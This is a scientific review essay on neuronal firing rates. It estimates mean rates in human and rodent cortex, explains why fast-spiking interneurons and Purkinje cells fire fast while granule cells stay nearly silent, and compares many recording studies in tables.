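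In *High-density single-unit human cortical recordings using the Neuropixels probe*, Chung, Sellers and colleagues (2022) isolated 596 units in eight patients, five of whom were awake, two anaesthetised and one asleep. The median rate was 0.91 Hz, and the middle half of the units fired between 0.50 and 1.69 Hz. A skewed distribution of the kind described below, with these quartiles, would have a mean of about 1.4 Hz across all detected units, including inhibitory cells.

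The median of 0.91 Hz is probably higher than the true median for neurons near the probe. The recordings lasted 10 to 23 minutes, in which a neuron firing at 0.01 Hz would produce 6 to 14 spikes. Chung and colleagues say that neurons with low rates probably fired too few spikes for the software to isolate them. Breathing and heartbeat also moved the brain relative to the probe by an average of 0.25 millimetres, more than 12 times the spacing between neighbouring rows of contacts. Recordings with more movement yielded fewer units. Including the two anaesthetised patients may have biased the median downward.

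Later studies have recorded many neurons but added less information about average firing rates. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings of 685 units in eight awake people who listened to sentences, and 61% of the units responded to speech. All the recordings came from the superior temporal gyrus, an area that processes speech, so their mean rate would describe a strongly stimulated area. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* (Silva, Marathe and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 1,152 neurons at nine sites in four people with epilepsy.

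Disease can also affect the measurements, as it did in Silva and colleagues' recordings. Between seizures, epileptic tissue produces brief abnormal discharges. The team chose sites with 71 to 309 of these during the recording, and the discharges changed the firing of 23% to 85% of the neurons at each site. The team analysed a 0.8-second window centred on each discharge, so at the site with the most discharges the windows add up to as much as four minutes in a recording of 9 to 23 minutes. An average over the whole recording would include this abnormal activity. However, most of the affected neurons also took part in normal brain rhythms and carried information about what the patient was doing or hearing.

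Safety rules limit which tissue researchers can study. Chung et al. and Leonard et al. inserted probes only where surgeons had already planned to remove tissue, usually to treat epilepsy or a tumour. Layard Horsfall, Toma et al. (2026), in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, extended the method to six British patients who were having a tube fitted to drain fluid from the brain. Until then, published human recordings with these probes had come from a few centres in the United States. The new patients widen the range of medical conditions studied, but their average age was 62.5 and they too needed brain surgery. No one has yet measured rates this way in healthy people.

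Excluding recordings with few spikes can raise the average further. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* reused Paulk and colleagues' data but left out the third patient because the recording contained very little spiking.

### The lognormal distribution

The firing rates of cortical neurons roughly follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. A neuron is therefore as likely to fire at four times the median rate as at a quarter of it. Chung and colleagues' quartiles fit this well, since the lower is 0.55 times the median and the upper is 1.86 times it, close to the inverse of 0.55. György Buzsáki and Kenji Mizuseki argued in a 2014 review that such distributions are common in the brain. *A Markov model for the temporal dynamics of balanced random networks* lists lognormal firing rates in the auditory cortex, hippocampus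 and entorhinal cortex of rats, and in the human cortex during sleep.

The main explanation comes from Alex Roxin and colleagues. Each neuron sums varied signals from many others, and this total input tends to differ from cell to cell along a bell curve. When most cells are near their firing threshold, equal increases in input multiply the firing rate by about the same factor. Suppose five neurons receive inputs of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 units relative to the average, and each extra unit doubles the rate. If the middle neuron fires at 0.3 Hz, the five rates are 0.075, 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 Hz. The symmetrical inputs produce rates with a long upper tail and a mean of 0.47 Hz.

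Recordings from spinal neurons support both steps. *Lognormal firing rate distribution reveals prominent fluctuation–driven regime in spinal motor networks* found that the voltage inside individual cells followed a bell curve and that firing rose more and more steeply with voltage. This evidence mostly concerns how one neuron's rate varies over time. Extending it to differences between neurons assumes that the cells respond to input in similar ways, and according to the paper, researchers do not yet fully understand the distribution across a population.

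Synaptic strengths may also contribute to the skew in firing rates. In *Heterogeneous Responses to Changes in Inhibitory Synaptic Strength in Networks*, simulated networks copied from cultured neurons had skewed, long-tailed rates, while a random network whose average synaptic strengths followed a bell curve had rates that also followed a bell curve. *The Flow of Axonal Information Among Hippocampal Subregions* follows Buzsáki and Mizuseki in suggesting, more generally, that rates are skewed because many varied factors multiply together, and such a product tends towards a lognormal distribution. These explanations are compatible with Roxin's, since uneven synapses would be one reason some neurons receive more input than others.

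### From the median to the mean

A lognormal distribution needs only two numbers: the median, *m*, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate, *σ*. The mean is then

mean = *m* × e^(*σ*²/2)

Suppose, for illustration, that the median is 0.3 Hz and *σ* is 1.5. The factor e^(1.125) is 3.08, so the mean is about 0.92 Hz. The busiest tenth of cells begins 1.28 standard deviations above the middle and produces Φ(*σ* − 1.28) = Φ(0.22), or about 59%, of the spikes, where Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

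In this population, the firing rate is 0.04 Hz at the 10th percentile, 2 Hz at the 90th and almost 10 Hz at the 99th. About 77% of cells fire more slowly than the mean. The slowest-firing half of the cells produces 7% of the spikes, and the fastest-firing 1% produces 20%.

With the median fixed at 0.3 Hz, the mean depends strongly on the spread:

| *σ* | Mean rate | Cells firing below 1 Hz | Spikes from the busiest tenth |
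|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.49 Hz | 89% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0.92 Hz | 79% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 2.2 Hz | 73% | 76% |

In all three rows, the median cortical neuron fires below 1 Hz, as do at least 73% of the cells. The mean rises above 1 Hz once *σ* passes about 1.55, so it is above 1 Hz when *σ* is 2.0. An experimenter would find it hard to distinguish these populations using a small sample, because they differ mainly in a few very active cells.

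Excluding slow-firing cells has a similar effect. *Differential encoding of temporally evolving color patterns across nearby V1 neurons*, a Neuropixels study of visual cortex, automatically removed units that fired below 0.5 Hz. In the population with *σ* = 1.5, that rule would discard 63% of the cells, raising the mean from 0.92 to 2.2 Hz and the median from 0.3 to 1.2 Hz.

The lognormal curve is an approximation, and is least reliable for the fastest cells. A curve with the same mean and median as O'Connor and colleagues' 106 neurons has a *σ* of about 1.8. It predicts that 40% of the cells fire below 1 Hz, close to the 44% they found, but also that the busiest tenth produces 69% of the spikes, compared with about 50% in the data. The curve has no upper limit, unlike the firing rate of a real neuron, so a mean calculated from a median and an assumed *σ* can be too high.

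### Is the mean above or below 1 Hz?

The evidence for a mean below 1 Hz is strongest for layers 2/3, 4 and 6, where identified excitatory cells in resting rats had mean rates between 0.5 and 0.9 Hz. Peyrache and colleagues found a mean of 0.3 Hz for human pyramidal cells, but they recorded from layers 2 and 3 of sleeping patients, so their figure leaves out the layer that was most active in rodents. One estimate based on the brain's energy supply gives an even lower average for the human cortex, 0.16 Hz.

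Mean firing rates of several hertz come from layer 5, from samples that mix cell types, and from some of the older human recordings. The mean of 7.35 Hz in O'Connor and colleagues' mice is hard to attribute to a bias towards active cells, but the sample probably includes interneurons.

De Kock and colleagues' figure of 1.55 Hz is the best of these estimates for excitatory cells across all layers, because it combines firing rates from identified cells with the number of cells of each type. Layer 5 raises it well above the means for layers 2/3, 4 and 6. The estimate comes from one area in one species, and from only 10 to 17 cells of each type.

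Chung and colleagues' quartiles imply a similar mean for the human cortex, about 1.4 Hz, but this figure includes inhibitory cells and leaves out many quiet neurons. If the probes missed half of the neurons within range, and those neurons were almost silent, the mean would fall to about 0.7 Hz. Human recordings are therefore compatible with a mean above or below 1 Hz.

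## Why do fast-spiking interneurons fire so much more, and how much do they add?

The mean firing rate of the cortex also depends on its inhibitory interneurons, which make up about a fifth of cortical neurons. The most active are the fast-spiking cells, most of which contain the protein parvalbumin. Kiritani, Pala and colleagues (2023), in *Membrane potential dynamics of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in mouse barrel cortex*, found that parvalbumin cells averaged 27.3 Hz in awake mice that were keeping their whiskers still, about 16 times the 1.7 Hz average of excitatory cells. Fast-spiking cells recover very quickly from each spike, and their voltage stays closer to the threshold for firing.

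### How the cells recover so quickly

In fast-spiking cells, much of the potassium that ends a spike leaves through Kv3 channels, which open and close unusually fast. Earlier experiments showed that these channels are necessary and sufficient for fast spiking, according to *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016).

Hu, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating*, timed the steps at body temperature in small patches of membrane from the axons of parvalbumin cells in the hippocampus. The potassium current started about 0.12 milliseconds after the sodium current. As the sodium channels shut after the peak of the spike, their conductance (how easily they let sodium through) fell with a time constant of 0.09 milliseconds, the time it took to drop to 37% of its starting value. The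 potassium conductance then fell with a time constant of 0.7 milliseconds, so after 2 milliseconds of this decline, only about 6% of it would remain to hold back the next spike.

Sodium channels also recover faster in parvalbumin cells than in pyramidal cells, according to the review *Physiological features of parvalbumin-expressing GABAergic interneurons contributing to high-frequency oscillations*. At −55 millivolts, however, they shut down more slowly, with a time constant of 19 milliseconds instead of 9. That voltage is close to the one between spikes, where a slow shutdown keeps more channels ready for the next spike. Hu and colleagues found that at the much higher voltages of the spike itself, the channels had shut almost completely within 0.25 milliseconds of the peak.

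The resulting spikes are very short, lasting 0.35 milliseconds at half their height in Kiritani and colleagues' parvalbumin cells, compared with 1.08 milliseconds in the excitatory cells. Among the human fast-spiking cells that Wang and colleagues studied, those with narrower spikes could fire faster. Each extra 0.1 milliseconds of width went with a drop of about 175 Hz in the highest momentary rate, the inverse of the shortest gap between two spikes.

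### Why input drives them harder

A cell that recovers quickly can fire often, but only when input drives it. Parvalbumin cells receive strong excitatory input from the thalamus and nearby excitatory cells. When experimenters use light to make pyramidal cells in layer 2/3 fire, neighbouring fast-spiking cells show larger and faster voltage changes than neighbouring pyramidal cells do.

Fast-spiking interneurons also need less input to fire. In Kiritani and colleagues' resting mice, the average membrane voltage was −52.7 millivolts in parvalbumin cells and −58.7 millivolts in excitatory cells. The firing threshold may be lower too. *Action Potential Initiation in Neocortical Inhibitory Interneurons* reports that the first part of the axon in parvalbumin cells has sodium channels that open at relatively low voltages, which presumably lowers the threshold. *Adaptations of the axon initial segment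 in fast-spiking interneurons* (Bakos, Tiszlavicz and colleagues, 2025) links the same part of the axon to low thresholds in human cells.

This has a large effect on how the cells respond to touch. Kiritani and colleagues found that between 5 and 20 milliseconds after a whisker touched an object, the voltage rose by an average of 3.2 millivolts in parvalbumin cells and 2.1 millivolts in excitatory cells, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet over the first 100 milliseconds, the firing rate rose by 41.1 Hz in the parvalbumin cells and only 1.6 Hz in the excitatory cells. Martins and colleagues cite a similar contrast, in which each extra millivolt adds about 9.2 Hz to the rate of a fast-spiking cell but only about 1 Hz to that of a "regular-spiking" cell (pyramidal cells are usually regular-spiking).

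The difference in firing rates probably sustains itself, because parvalbumin cells inhibit the excitatory cells around them. Kiritani and colleagues suggest that this inhibition helps keep excitatory firing rates low.

### Maximum and everyday rates

The best-known figures for fast-spiking cells are their maximum firing rates. Wang and colleagues injected current into 92 of these cells in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, 22 of them with epilepsy. They raised the current in half-second steps until the spikes became too small to count. The highest rate each cell reached over a step averaged 338 Hz and ranged from 191 to 641 Hz. Cells from patients with and without epilepsy did not differ significantly. The same test gave averages of 450 Hz in monkeys, 415 Hz in the visual cortex of mice and 215 Hz in the entorhinal cortex of mice, a region next to the hippocampus.

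Pyramidal cells have much lower maximum firing rates than fast-spiking interneurons. NeuroElectro, a database of neurons' electrical properties, lists maximum rates of 185 Hz for fast-spiking cells, 47 Hz for other inhibitory cells and 18 Hz for excitatory cells in layers 2/3 of barrel cortex. In *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, fast-spiking cells in brain slices from young epilepsy patients followed electrical pulses reliably at 20, 50 and 100 Hz, while pyramidal cells did so at 20 Hz but not at 50 or 100 Hz.

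Average rates in living animals are far below these maximums:

| Cells | State | How researchers identified them | Mean rate | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parvalbumin cells, mouse barrel cortex | Awake, whiskers still | Fluorescent label | 27.3 Hz | 49 |
| Fast-spiking cells, cat cortex | Awake | Firing pattern | 23.7 Hz | – |
| Fast-spiking cells, macaque striatum (three studies) | Awake, at rest | – | 8.7, 10.1 and 12.8 Hz | 42, 36 and 64 |
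| Interneurons of all types, human temporal cortex | Asleep | Spike shape | 2 Hz | – |

The mouse figure is the most reliable of these because Kiritani and colleagues used a microscope to guide the pipette to glowing cells, which avoided favouring active ones. The rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 Hz, so the standard error of the mean is about 2.9 Hz. The mean is between a fifteenth and a seventh of the maximum rates from mouse slices and barrel cortex.

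Martins and colleagues take the cat figure from a 2001 study by Mircea Steriade and colleagues, which also found 14.9 Hz in slow-wave sleep and 30.6 Hz in REM sleep. Its regular-spiking cells averaged 9.4 Hz in waking, several times the rate of excitatory cells in resting rodents, so the sample may have favoured active cells. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* collects the macaque figures, which come from the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, and may not apply to cortical cells. The human figure comes from Peyrache and colleagues.

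Studies disagree about how movement affects these rates. In *State-dependent cell-type-specific membrane potential dynamics and unitary synaptic inputs in awake mice*, Pala and Petersen (2018) found that the voltage of parvalbumin cells in layers 2/3 rose when mice whisked. But they also cite whole-cell recordings by Gentet and colleagues (2010) in which fast-spiking cells in the same layers fired less during whisking. Kiritani and colleagues' parvalbumin cells fired 10.6 Hz faster when whisking began but showed no significant change over longer bouts. Parvalbumin cells also fire at high rates during a task. In *Parvalbumin-Expressing GABAergic Neurons in Mouse Barrel Cortex*, Sachidhanandam, Sermet and Petersen (2016) reported high rates both before and after the stimulus in mice trained to lick a spout when a whisker moved.

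Very fast firing does occur in behaving animals, but only in brief bursts. Wang and colleagues recorded 18 probable fast-spiking cells in a monkey staring at a target. The cells' highest momentary rates averaged 746 Hz, and about one in 20 gaps between spikes corresponded to a rate above 363 Hz, which means a gap of less than 2.8 milliseconds. If one gap in 20 is that short in a cell averaging 10 Hz, the short gaps take up less than 1.4 milliseconds of each second.

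### Why narrow spikes are an imperfect label

Ordinary electrodes cannot detect parvalbumin, so researchers often treat any unit with narrow spikes as a fast-spiking cell. This method can mislabel other inhibitory cells. When Kiritani and colleagues plotted firing rate against spike width for labelled cells, parvalbumin and excitatory cells formed separate groups, but two other inhibitory types overlapped with both. Somatostatin cells had spikes 0.57 milliseconds wide and fired at 6.5 Hz (73 cells), while vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) cells had spikes 0.80 milliseconds wide and fired at 10.2 Hz (25 cells).

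Sorting cells by spike width therefore tends to make the difference in firing rate look smaller than it is. Somatostatin cells lower the narrow group's average, and VIP cells raise the wide group's average, which researchers attribute to pyramidal cells. Parvalbumin is also an imperfect label, because some fast-spiking cells contain somatostatin or VIP instead, according to Wang and colleagues.

The share of narrow-spiking units in a sample is also a poor measure of how common fast-spiking cells are. In the monkey Wang and colleagues recorded, 18 of 22 units (82%) had narrow spikes, although interneurons of all types make up only about a fifth of cortical neurons. Either the electrodes were more likely to detect active cells, or some narrow spikes came from other types of neuron.

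### What one of their spikes costs

After a spike, pumps have to remove the sodium that entered the cell. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that cells spend as fuel, so the amount of sodium largely sets the cost of the spike. As *A dynamic clamp protocol to artificially modify cell capacitance* explains, the minimum charge is

*Q* = *C* × Δ*V*

where *C* is the membrane's capacitance (the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt) and Δ*V* is the height of the spike. With a typical capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, a spike of 100 millivolts needs at least 100 nanocoulombs of sodium per square centimetre. Real spikes need more, because some sodium enters while potassium is leaving and the two charges cancel out.

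Brief spikes should waste sodium, since potassium has to start flowing out early to end them, while sodium is still flowing in. Measurements at the cell body in mice support this. Carter and Bean (2009), in *Sodium entry during action potentials of mammalian central neurons*, found that pyramidal cells took in only about 25% more sodium than the minimum. Fast-spiking cells were less efficient because their sodium channels did not shut completely as the voltage fell. In a computer model of a mouse fast-spiking cell, Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010), in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, calculated a sodium charge of 315 nanocoulombs per square centimetre, 2.4 times the minimum of 129. They also compared seven model neurons and found that a spike's energy use depends mainly on how much the two currents overlap and is poorly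 predicted by the spike's width.

Hu and colleagues' recordings from axons suggest the opposite. The median sodium charge was only 1.6 times the minimum, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 times in an earlier study of axons from layer 5 pyramidal cells. The sodium channels shut quickly and the Kv3 channels opened late, which kept the overlap between their currents small. The axon is the better place to measure because it holds more than 95% of these cells' sodium channels. Hu and colleagues worked in the hippocampus, so cells in the neocortex could differ. Most of their recordings also came from animals no more than three weeks old, and the ratio fell with age, so 1.6 may be too high for adults.

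So a fast-spiking cell's spike probably uses about as much energy per square centimetre of axon as a pyramidal cell's, or up to 30% less if the spikes are equally tall. The total energy per spike also depends on how much membrane the spike crosses, which these ratios don't include. A cell with a short axon could use little energy per spike even if its channels were inefficient.

### Their share of neurons and spikes

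In rodents, fast-spiking cells make up roughly 7% to 10% of cortical neurons. *Abnormalities in Cortical GABAergic Interneurons of the Primary Motor Cortex*, a mouse study, reports that interneurons are about 20% of neocortical neurons and that about half of them are fast-spiking, or 10% of the total. Wang and colleagues put fast-spiking cells at a third to 40% of interneurons, which would be 7% to 8% of the total.

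The share in humans is less certain. Martins and colleagues assume 3% for the whole cortex, based on a general study of firing types rather than a count of human cells. They also assume 0% for the frontal lobe, which is implausible because Wang and colleagues recorded fast-spiking cells in tissue from the frontal and temporal cortex of monkeys. If interneurons are also a fifth of cortical neurons in humans, the 3% figure implies that only 15% of interneurons are fast-spiking, less than half the lowest rodent figure.

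Even a small share of neurons can produce a large share of the spikes. Suppose that 80% of cortical neurons are excitatory, 10% are parvalbumin cells and 10% are other inhibitory cells. With Kiritani and colleagues' rates, and about 8 Hz for the other inhibitory cells, the contributions to the cortical mean are:

0.80 × 1.7 + 0.10 × 27.3 + 0.10 × 8 = 1.4 + 2.7 + 0.8 = 4.9 Hz

Parvalbumin cells would then produce about 56% of the spikes, or 44% if they made up 7% of the neurons and other inhibitory cells made up 13%. The mean firing rate for all neurons would be nearly three times the mean for excitatory cells, which helps to explain why O'Connor and colleagues' unlabelled sample fired so much faster than de Kock and colleagues' excitatory cells. Parvalbumin cells' share of spikes is probably lower across the full depth of the cortex, because Kiritani and colleagues recorded mainly from the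 top 0.6 millimetres, and in their data deeper excitatory cells fired faster while deeper parvalbumin cells fired more slowly.

### Can the human cortex average 0.16 Hz?

These cells are a problem for the energy-based estimate of 0.16 Hz for human cortical neurons. If 5% of cortical neurons are fast-spiking and fire at 10 Hz, they alone add 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 Hz to the mean, three times the estimate for all cortical neurons together. Other shares and rates give:

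| Mean rate of fast-spiking cells | 3% of neurons | 5% of neurons | 10% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 0.06 Hz | 0.10 Hz | 0.20 Hz |
| 10 Hz | 0.30 Hz | 0.50 Hz | 1.00 Hz |
| 27.3 Hz | 0.82 Hz | 1.37 Hz | 2.73 Hz |

A smaller share of fast-spiking cells would not solve the problem on its own. Even if they made up only 3% of neurons and every other neuron in the cortex were silent, they could average at most 5.3 Hz.

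Fast-spiking cells might also use less energy per spike, which would allow more spikes on the same energy supply. But for these cells to add 0.5 Hz within that supply, each of their spikes would have to use less than a third as much energy as the average spike in the estimate, even if no energy were left for pyramidal cells. The difference in sodium efficiency is far too small for that, so the saving would have to come from having much less membrane or synapses that use less energy.

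The firing rate is the least certain of these numbers, because the averages of 10 Hz and above come from other species or from outside the cortex. Human fast-spiking cells may well fire more slowly than those of mice. But even the low rate from Peyrache and colleagues' sleeping patients is too high to fit the energy-based estimate. If interneurons of all types make up 20% of cortical neurons and average 2 Hz, they alone add 0.4 Hz to the cortical average, two and a half times that estimate. Undetected silent pyramidal cells can't explain this excess, because the calculation uses the interneurons' share of all neurons, not of recorded ones. For the excess to disappear, the recordings would also have to have missed many slow-firing interneurons.

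The 0.16 Hz figure is therefore the assumption most likely to be wrong, at least as an average over all types of cortical neurons. It could still be close to the average for pyramidal cells alone if many of them are nearly silent.

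## Why do Purkinje cells fire constantly while granule cells stay nearly silent?

Purkinje cells fire constantly because their own ion channels repeatedly bring them to threshold, even without input. Granule cells usually fire only when several inputs arrive close together. In awake mice, Purkinje cells average about 60 to 105 Hz, while granule cells average about 0.1 to 0.8 Hz when the animal is still.

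Granule cells and Purkinje cells belong to the same circuit. Mossy fibres, which are axons from the brainstem and spinal cord, excite granule cells. The granule cells' axons, called parallel fibres, excite Purkinje cells and nearby inhibitory interneurons. Purkinje cells inhibit the cerebellar nuclei, clusters of neurons deep in the cerebellum that send its output to the rest of the brain. Climbing fibres, which are axons from a part of the brainstem called the inferior olive, excite Purkinje cells directly.

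### How a Purkinje cell paces itself

Purkinje cells fire tonically, meaning continuously and without any particular stimulus. In cerebellar slices from young rodents, they fire at about 50 Hz (one spike every 20 milliseconds) even when drugs block all their synaptic inputs, according to earlier work cited in *Control of voluntary and optogenetically perturbed locomotion by spike rate and timing* (Sarnaik and Raman, 2018).

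*A Reinterpretation of the Relationship Between Persistent and Resurgent Sodium Currents* (2024) describes three components of the sodium current in Purkinje cells. The transient current produces the rising part of the spike and then shuts off quickly. The persistent current does not shut off like this, so sodium keeps entering between spikes and helps raise the voltage back to threshold. The resurgent current flows while the voltage is falling after the peak.

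Sodium channels normally inactivate during a spike, but in Purkinje cells a blocking particle plugs some of the open channels before they can inactivate, as Yan, Pablo and colleagues (2014) explain in *FGF14 modulates resurgent sodium current in mouse cerebellar Purkinje neurons*. As the voltage falls, the particle comes loose and sodium briefly flows in again, pushing the cell towards its next spike. Plugged channels should also be ready to reopen sooner than inactivated ones.

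Indira Raman and Bruce Bean discovered the resurgent sodium current in Purkinje cells in the late 1990s. *Resurgent Sodium Current in Neurons of the Cerebral Cortex* (Quattrocolo, Dunville and Nigro, 2021) reports that researchers have since found it in around 20 types of neuron. The current alone is therefore not enough to make a cell fire at 50 Hz.

Experiments that reduce the sodium current slow Purkinje cells. *The sorting receptor Rer1 controls Purkinje cell function* (2017) compared slices from normal mice with slices from mice whose Purkinje cells lacked the protein Rer1. The average rate fell from 44 to 8.5 Hz, and the share of cells that did not fire rose from 9% to 65%. The resurgent current was smaller, but probably because the cells had fewer sodium channels at their surface, which would weaken the other sodium currents too. Yan and colleagues' experiment also didn't isolate the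 resurgent current. Reducing the protein FGF14 weakened that current, but it also left fewer sodium channels available and made them inactivate faster.

These results show that Purkinje cells need plenty of working sodium channels, but not how much the resurgent current itself contributes. It is also unclear how the channels produce this current, according to *Intrinsic mechanisms in the gating of resurgent Na+ currents* (Ransdell, Moreno and colleagues, 2022).

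### Simple spikes and complex spikes

The spikes that a Purkinje cell produces by itself, or in response to parallel fibres, are called simple spikes. A climbing fibre triggers a different event, the complex spike, about once a second. It consists of a large spike followed by a burst of smaller "spikelets". Burroughs, Wise and colleagues (2016), in *The dynamic relationship between cerebellar Purkinje cell simple spikes and the spikelet*, counted zero to nine spikelets per complex spike in anaesthetised rats, about three on average.

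Simple spikes stop briefly after each complex spike, for a median of 69 milliseconds in these rats. Researchers use the pause to confirm that both kinds of spike come from the same cell.

Complex spikes matter for movement and learning but add little to the firing rate. At one per second, they add just over 1% to the output of a cell that fires 80 simple spikes a second. Even if the first spike and three spikelets of each complex spike all travelled down the axon, they would add only 5%. The rates below therefore count only simple spikes.

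### Purkinje cell rates in awake animals

Sarnaik and Raman recorded from Purkinje cells in mice that could rest or run on a freely turning wheel. They used loose cell-attached recording in an area whose activity changes with each stride. The cells averaged 93 Hz at rest and 119 Hz during running, a 28% increase.

Four other teams found lower rates at rest. Two used patch pipettes in two other areas (Jelitai, Puggioni and colleagues, 2016, *Dendritic excitation–inhibition balance shapes cerebellar output during motor behaviour*; Chen, Augustine and Chadderton, 2016, *The cerebellum linearly encodes whisker position during voluntary movement*). Another used glass electrodes across the whole cerebellar cortex (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2014, *Cerebellar modules operate at different frequencies*), and the fourth used Neuropixels probes (Beau, Herzfeld and colleagues, 2025, *A deep learning strategy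 to identify cell types across species*).

| Source | Animal and area | State | Mean rate | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnaik and Raman | Mouse, lobulus simplex | Resting | 93 Hz | 35 |
| Sarnaik and Raman | Mouse, lobulus simplex | Running | 119 Hz | 35 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mouse, zebrin-negative zones | Resting | 96 Hz | 47 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mouse, zebrin-positive zones | Resting | 61 Hz | 57 |
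| Jelitai and colleagues | Mouse, lobule V | Resting | 67 Hz | 38 |
| Chen and colleagues (2016) | Mouse, Crus I | Whiskers still | 62 Hz | 70 |
| Beau and colleagues | Mouse, several areas | Awake | 105 Hz | 69 |
| Burroughs and colleagues | Cat, Crus I | Resting | 40 Hz | 4 |

Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between zones. Purkinje cells form stripes that contain different amounts of zebrin, an enzyme that helps break down sugar. Zhou and colleagues found that cells in zebrin-negative stripes fired more than 50% faster than those in zebrin-positive stripes. Among 17 cells in neighbouring stripes, the zebrin-negative cells averaged 76 Hz and the zebrin-positive cells 36 Hz, so location alone cannot explain the difference.

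The difference in firing rate between zebrin stripes seems to arise within the Purkinje cells themselves. It persisted when Zhou and colleagues altered the cells' synaptic input, but shrank when they blocked TRPC3, a channel that lets positive ions into the cell. The 104 cells in their main sample averaged 77 Hz. Humans also have zebrin stripes, so a human average would depend on how many Purkinje cells lie in each kind of stripe.

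The cat average is too imprecise to show a difference between species. The four cells ranged from 6 to 89 Hz, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±57 Hz. The 61 cells that Burroughs and colleagues recorded in anaesthetised rats averaged 32 Hz, but both the species and the anaesthetic could have contributed to that low rate.

Rates in awake mice are also higher than the 50 Hz of isolated cells. Age probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the normal cells in the Rer1 experiment fired at only 44 Hz in slices from mice six to seven weeks old. Purkinje cells in a living animal receive both excitation and inhibition, and the higher rates suggest excitation has the larger effect.

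The average firing rate of Purkinje cells is easier to estimate than that of cortical neurons, because Purkinje cells are rarely silent and their rates vary less. The 70 cells that Chen and colleagues recorded fired between 20 and 188 Hz, a ninefold range, whereas rates within a single layer of the cortex vary more than a hundredfold.

### What constant firing makes possible

A Purkinje cell can signal a change by firing either more or less, whereas a neuron that fires once every ten seconds can do so only by firing more. When a Purkinje cell fires less, it reduces its inhibition of the cerebellar nuclei. Its high rate makes this change quick to detect. At 93 Hz it fires about nine spikes in 100 milliseconds, so a fall to half that rate can be detected within that time. At 1 Hz, the same proportional change would take many seconds to detect.

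Purkinje cells can fire faster or more slowly when an animal moves. In Jelitai and colleagues' mice, 21 cells fired faster during locomotion, 14 fired more slowly and three did not change. Chen and colleagues found that 40 of 70 cells sped up during whisking and seven slowed down. In 44 cells, the firing rate changed almost linearly with whisker position. Sarnaik and Raman found that firing rates rose and fell within each stride, which lasted about 0.2 seconds, between an average minimum of 81 Hz and an average maximum of 159 Hz.

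The timing can be equally precise in other movements. In *Cerebellar control of targeted tongue movements*, Bina, Ciapponi and colleagues (2025) recorded 84 Purkinje cells in mice licking from a water spout. In 58, the simple spike rate rose and fell in time with individual licks. Complex spikes were more closely tied to the start and end of a licking bout.

Jelitai and colleagues found that whether a Purkinje cell speeds up or slows down during locomotion depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Locomotion increased the excitation from granule cells, but it also raised the firing rate of inhibitory interneurons from 20 to 60 Hz. When the team used light to silence those interneurons, all 16 Purkinje cells tested fired faster, including those that had slowed down during locomotion.

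Neurons of the cerebellar nuclei, which Purkinje cells inhibit, also fire without input. Sarnaik and Raman cite a rate of about 70 Hz in slices with the neurons' inputs blocked. In awake mice, they found averages of 85 Hz at rest and 101 Hz during running. These rates are surprising given how much inhibition the neurons receive. *Activity of Cerebellar Nuclei Neurons Correlates with ZebrinII Identity* (2021) gives a ratio of about 40 Purkinje cells to each nuclear neuron in adult mice. If each Purkinje cell fires at 93 Hz, about 3,700 inhibitory spikes reach a nuclear neuron every second.

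Purkinje cells inhibit neurons in the cerebellar nuclei, yet the average firing rates of both rose during running, although the increase in the nuclei fell just short of statistical significance. Mossy fibres also excite the nuclei directly, and this extra excitation may outweigh the extra inhibition. The output of the cerebellum is therefore not simply the inverse of Purkinje cell activity.

### Granule cell rates at rest and during movement

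*Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* (Powell, Mathy and colleagues, 2015) reports whole-cell recordings from mice on a spherical treadmill. While the mice sat quietly, 27 granule cells averaged 0.12 Hz, and 62% did not fire. Seven of the recordings lasted long enough to include locomotion, and the average rate in those cells rose from 0.09 Hz at rest to 5.3 Hz. Jelitai and colleagues also recorded in lobule V of the cerebellum and found a similar resting rate, but a higher rate during locomotion than Powell's team did.

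In *Serial processing of kinematic signals by cerebellar circuitry during voluntary whisking*, Chen, Augustine and Chadderton (2017) studied an area that receives signals from the whiskers. Their two recording methods gave very different resting rates.

| Source | Method | Rate at rest | Rate during movement | Cells at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and colleagues | Whole-cell | 0.12 Hz | 5.3 Hz (7 cells) | 27 |
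| Jelitai and colleagues | Patch-clamp | 0.14 Hz | 10.2 Hz | 13 |
| Chen and colleagues (2017) | Whole-cell | 0.8 Hz | – | 32 |
| Chen and colleagues (2017) | Cell-attached | 4.8 Hz | – | 13 |
| Chen and colleagues (2017) | Both combined | 1.9 Hz | 4.2 Hz | 45 |

Silent neurons probably explain the sixfold gap between the two methods. In whole-cell recordings, the team could recognise a granule cell by its electrical properties even if it never fired, and 26 of the 32 cells were silent at rest. In cell-attached recordings, they could not identify silent granule cells. Averaging the whole-cell data over only the six active cells gives 0.8 × 32/6, or about 4.3 Hz, which is close to the cell-attached figure. The 0.8 Hz average is therefore the better estimate for all granule cells in that area, and the combined average of 1.9 Hz is too high.

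The whole-cell average is imprecise because few cells produced the spikes. Its standard error is 0.5 Hz, so it does not clearly conflict with the 0.12 and 0.14 Hz found in lobule V.

Over a whole day, the average would depend on how much the animal moves. Applying the rates from lobule V gives:

| Share of time spent moving | With Powell and colleagues' rates | With Jelitai and colleagues' rates |
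|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 Hz | 0.14 Hz |
| 10% | 0.64 Hz | 1.1 Hz |
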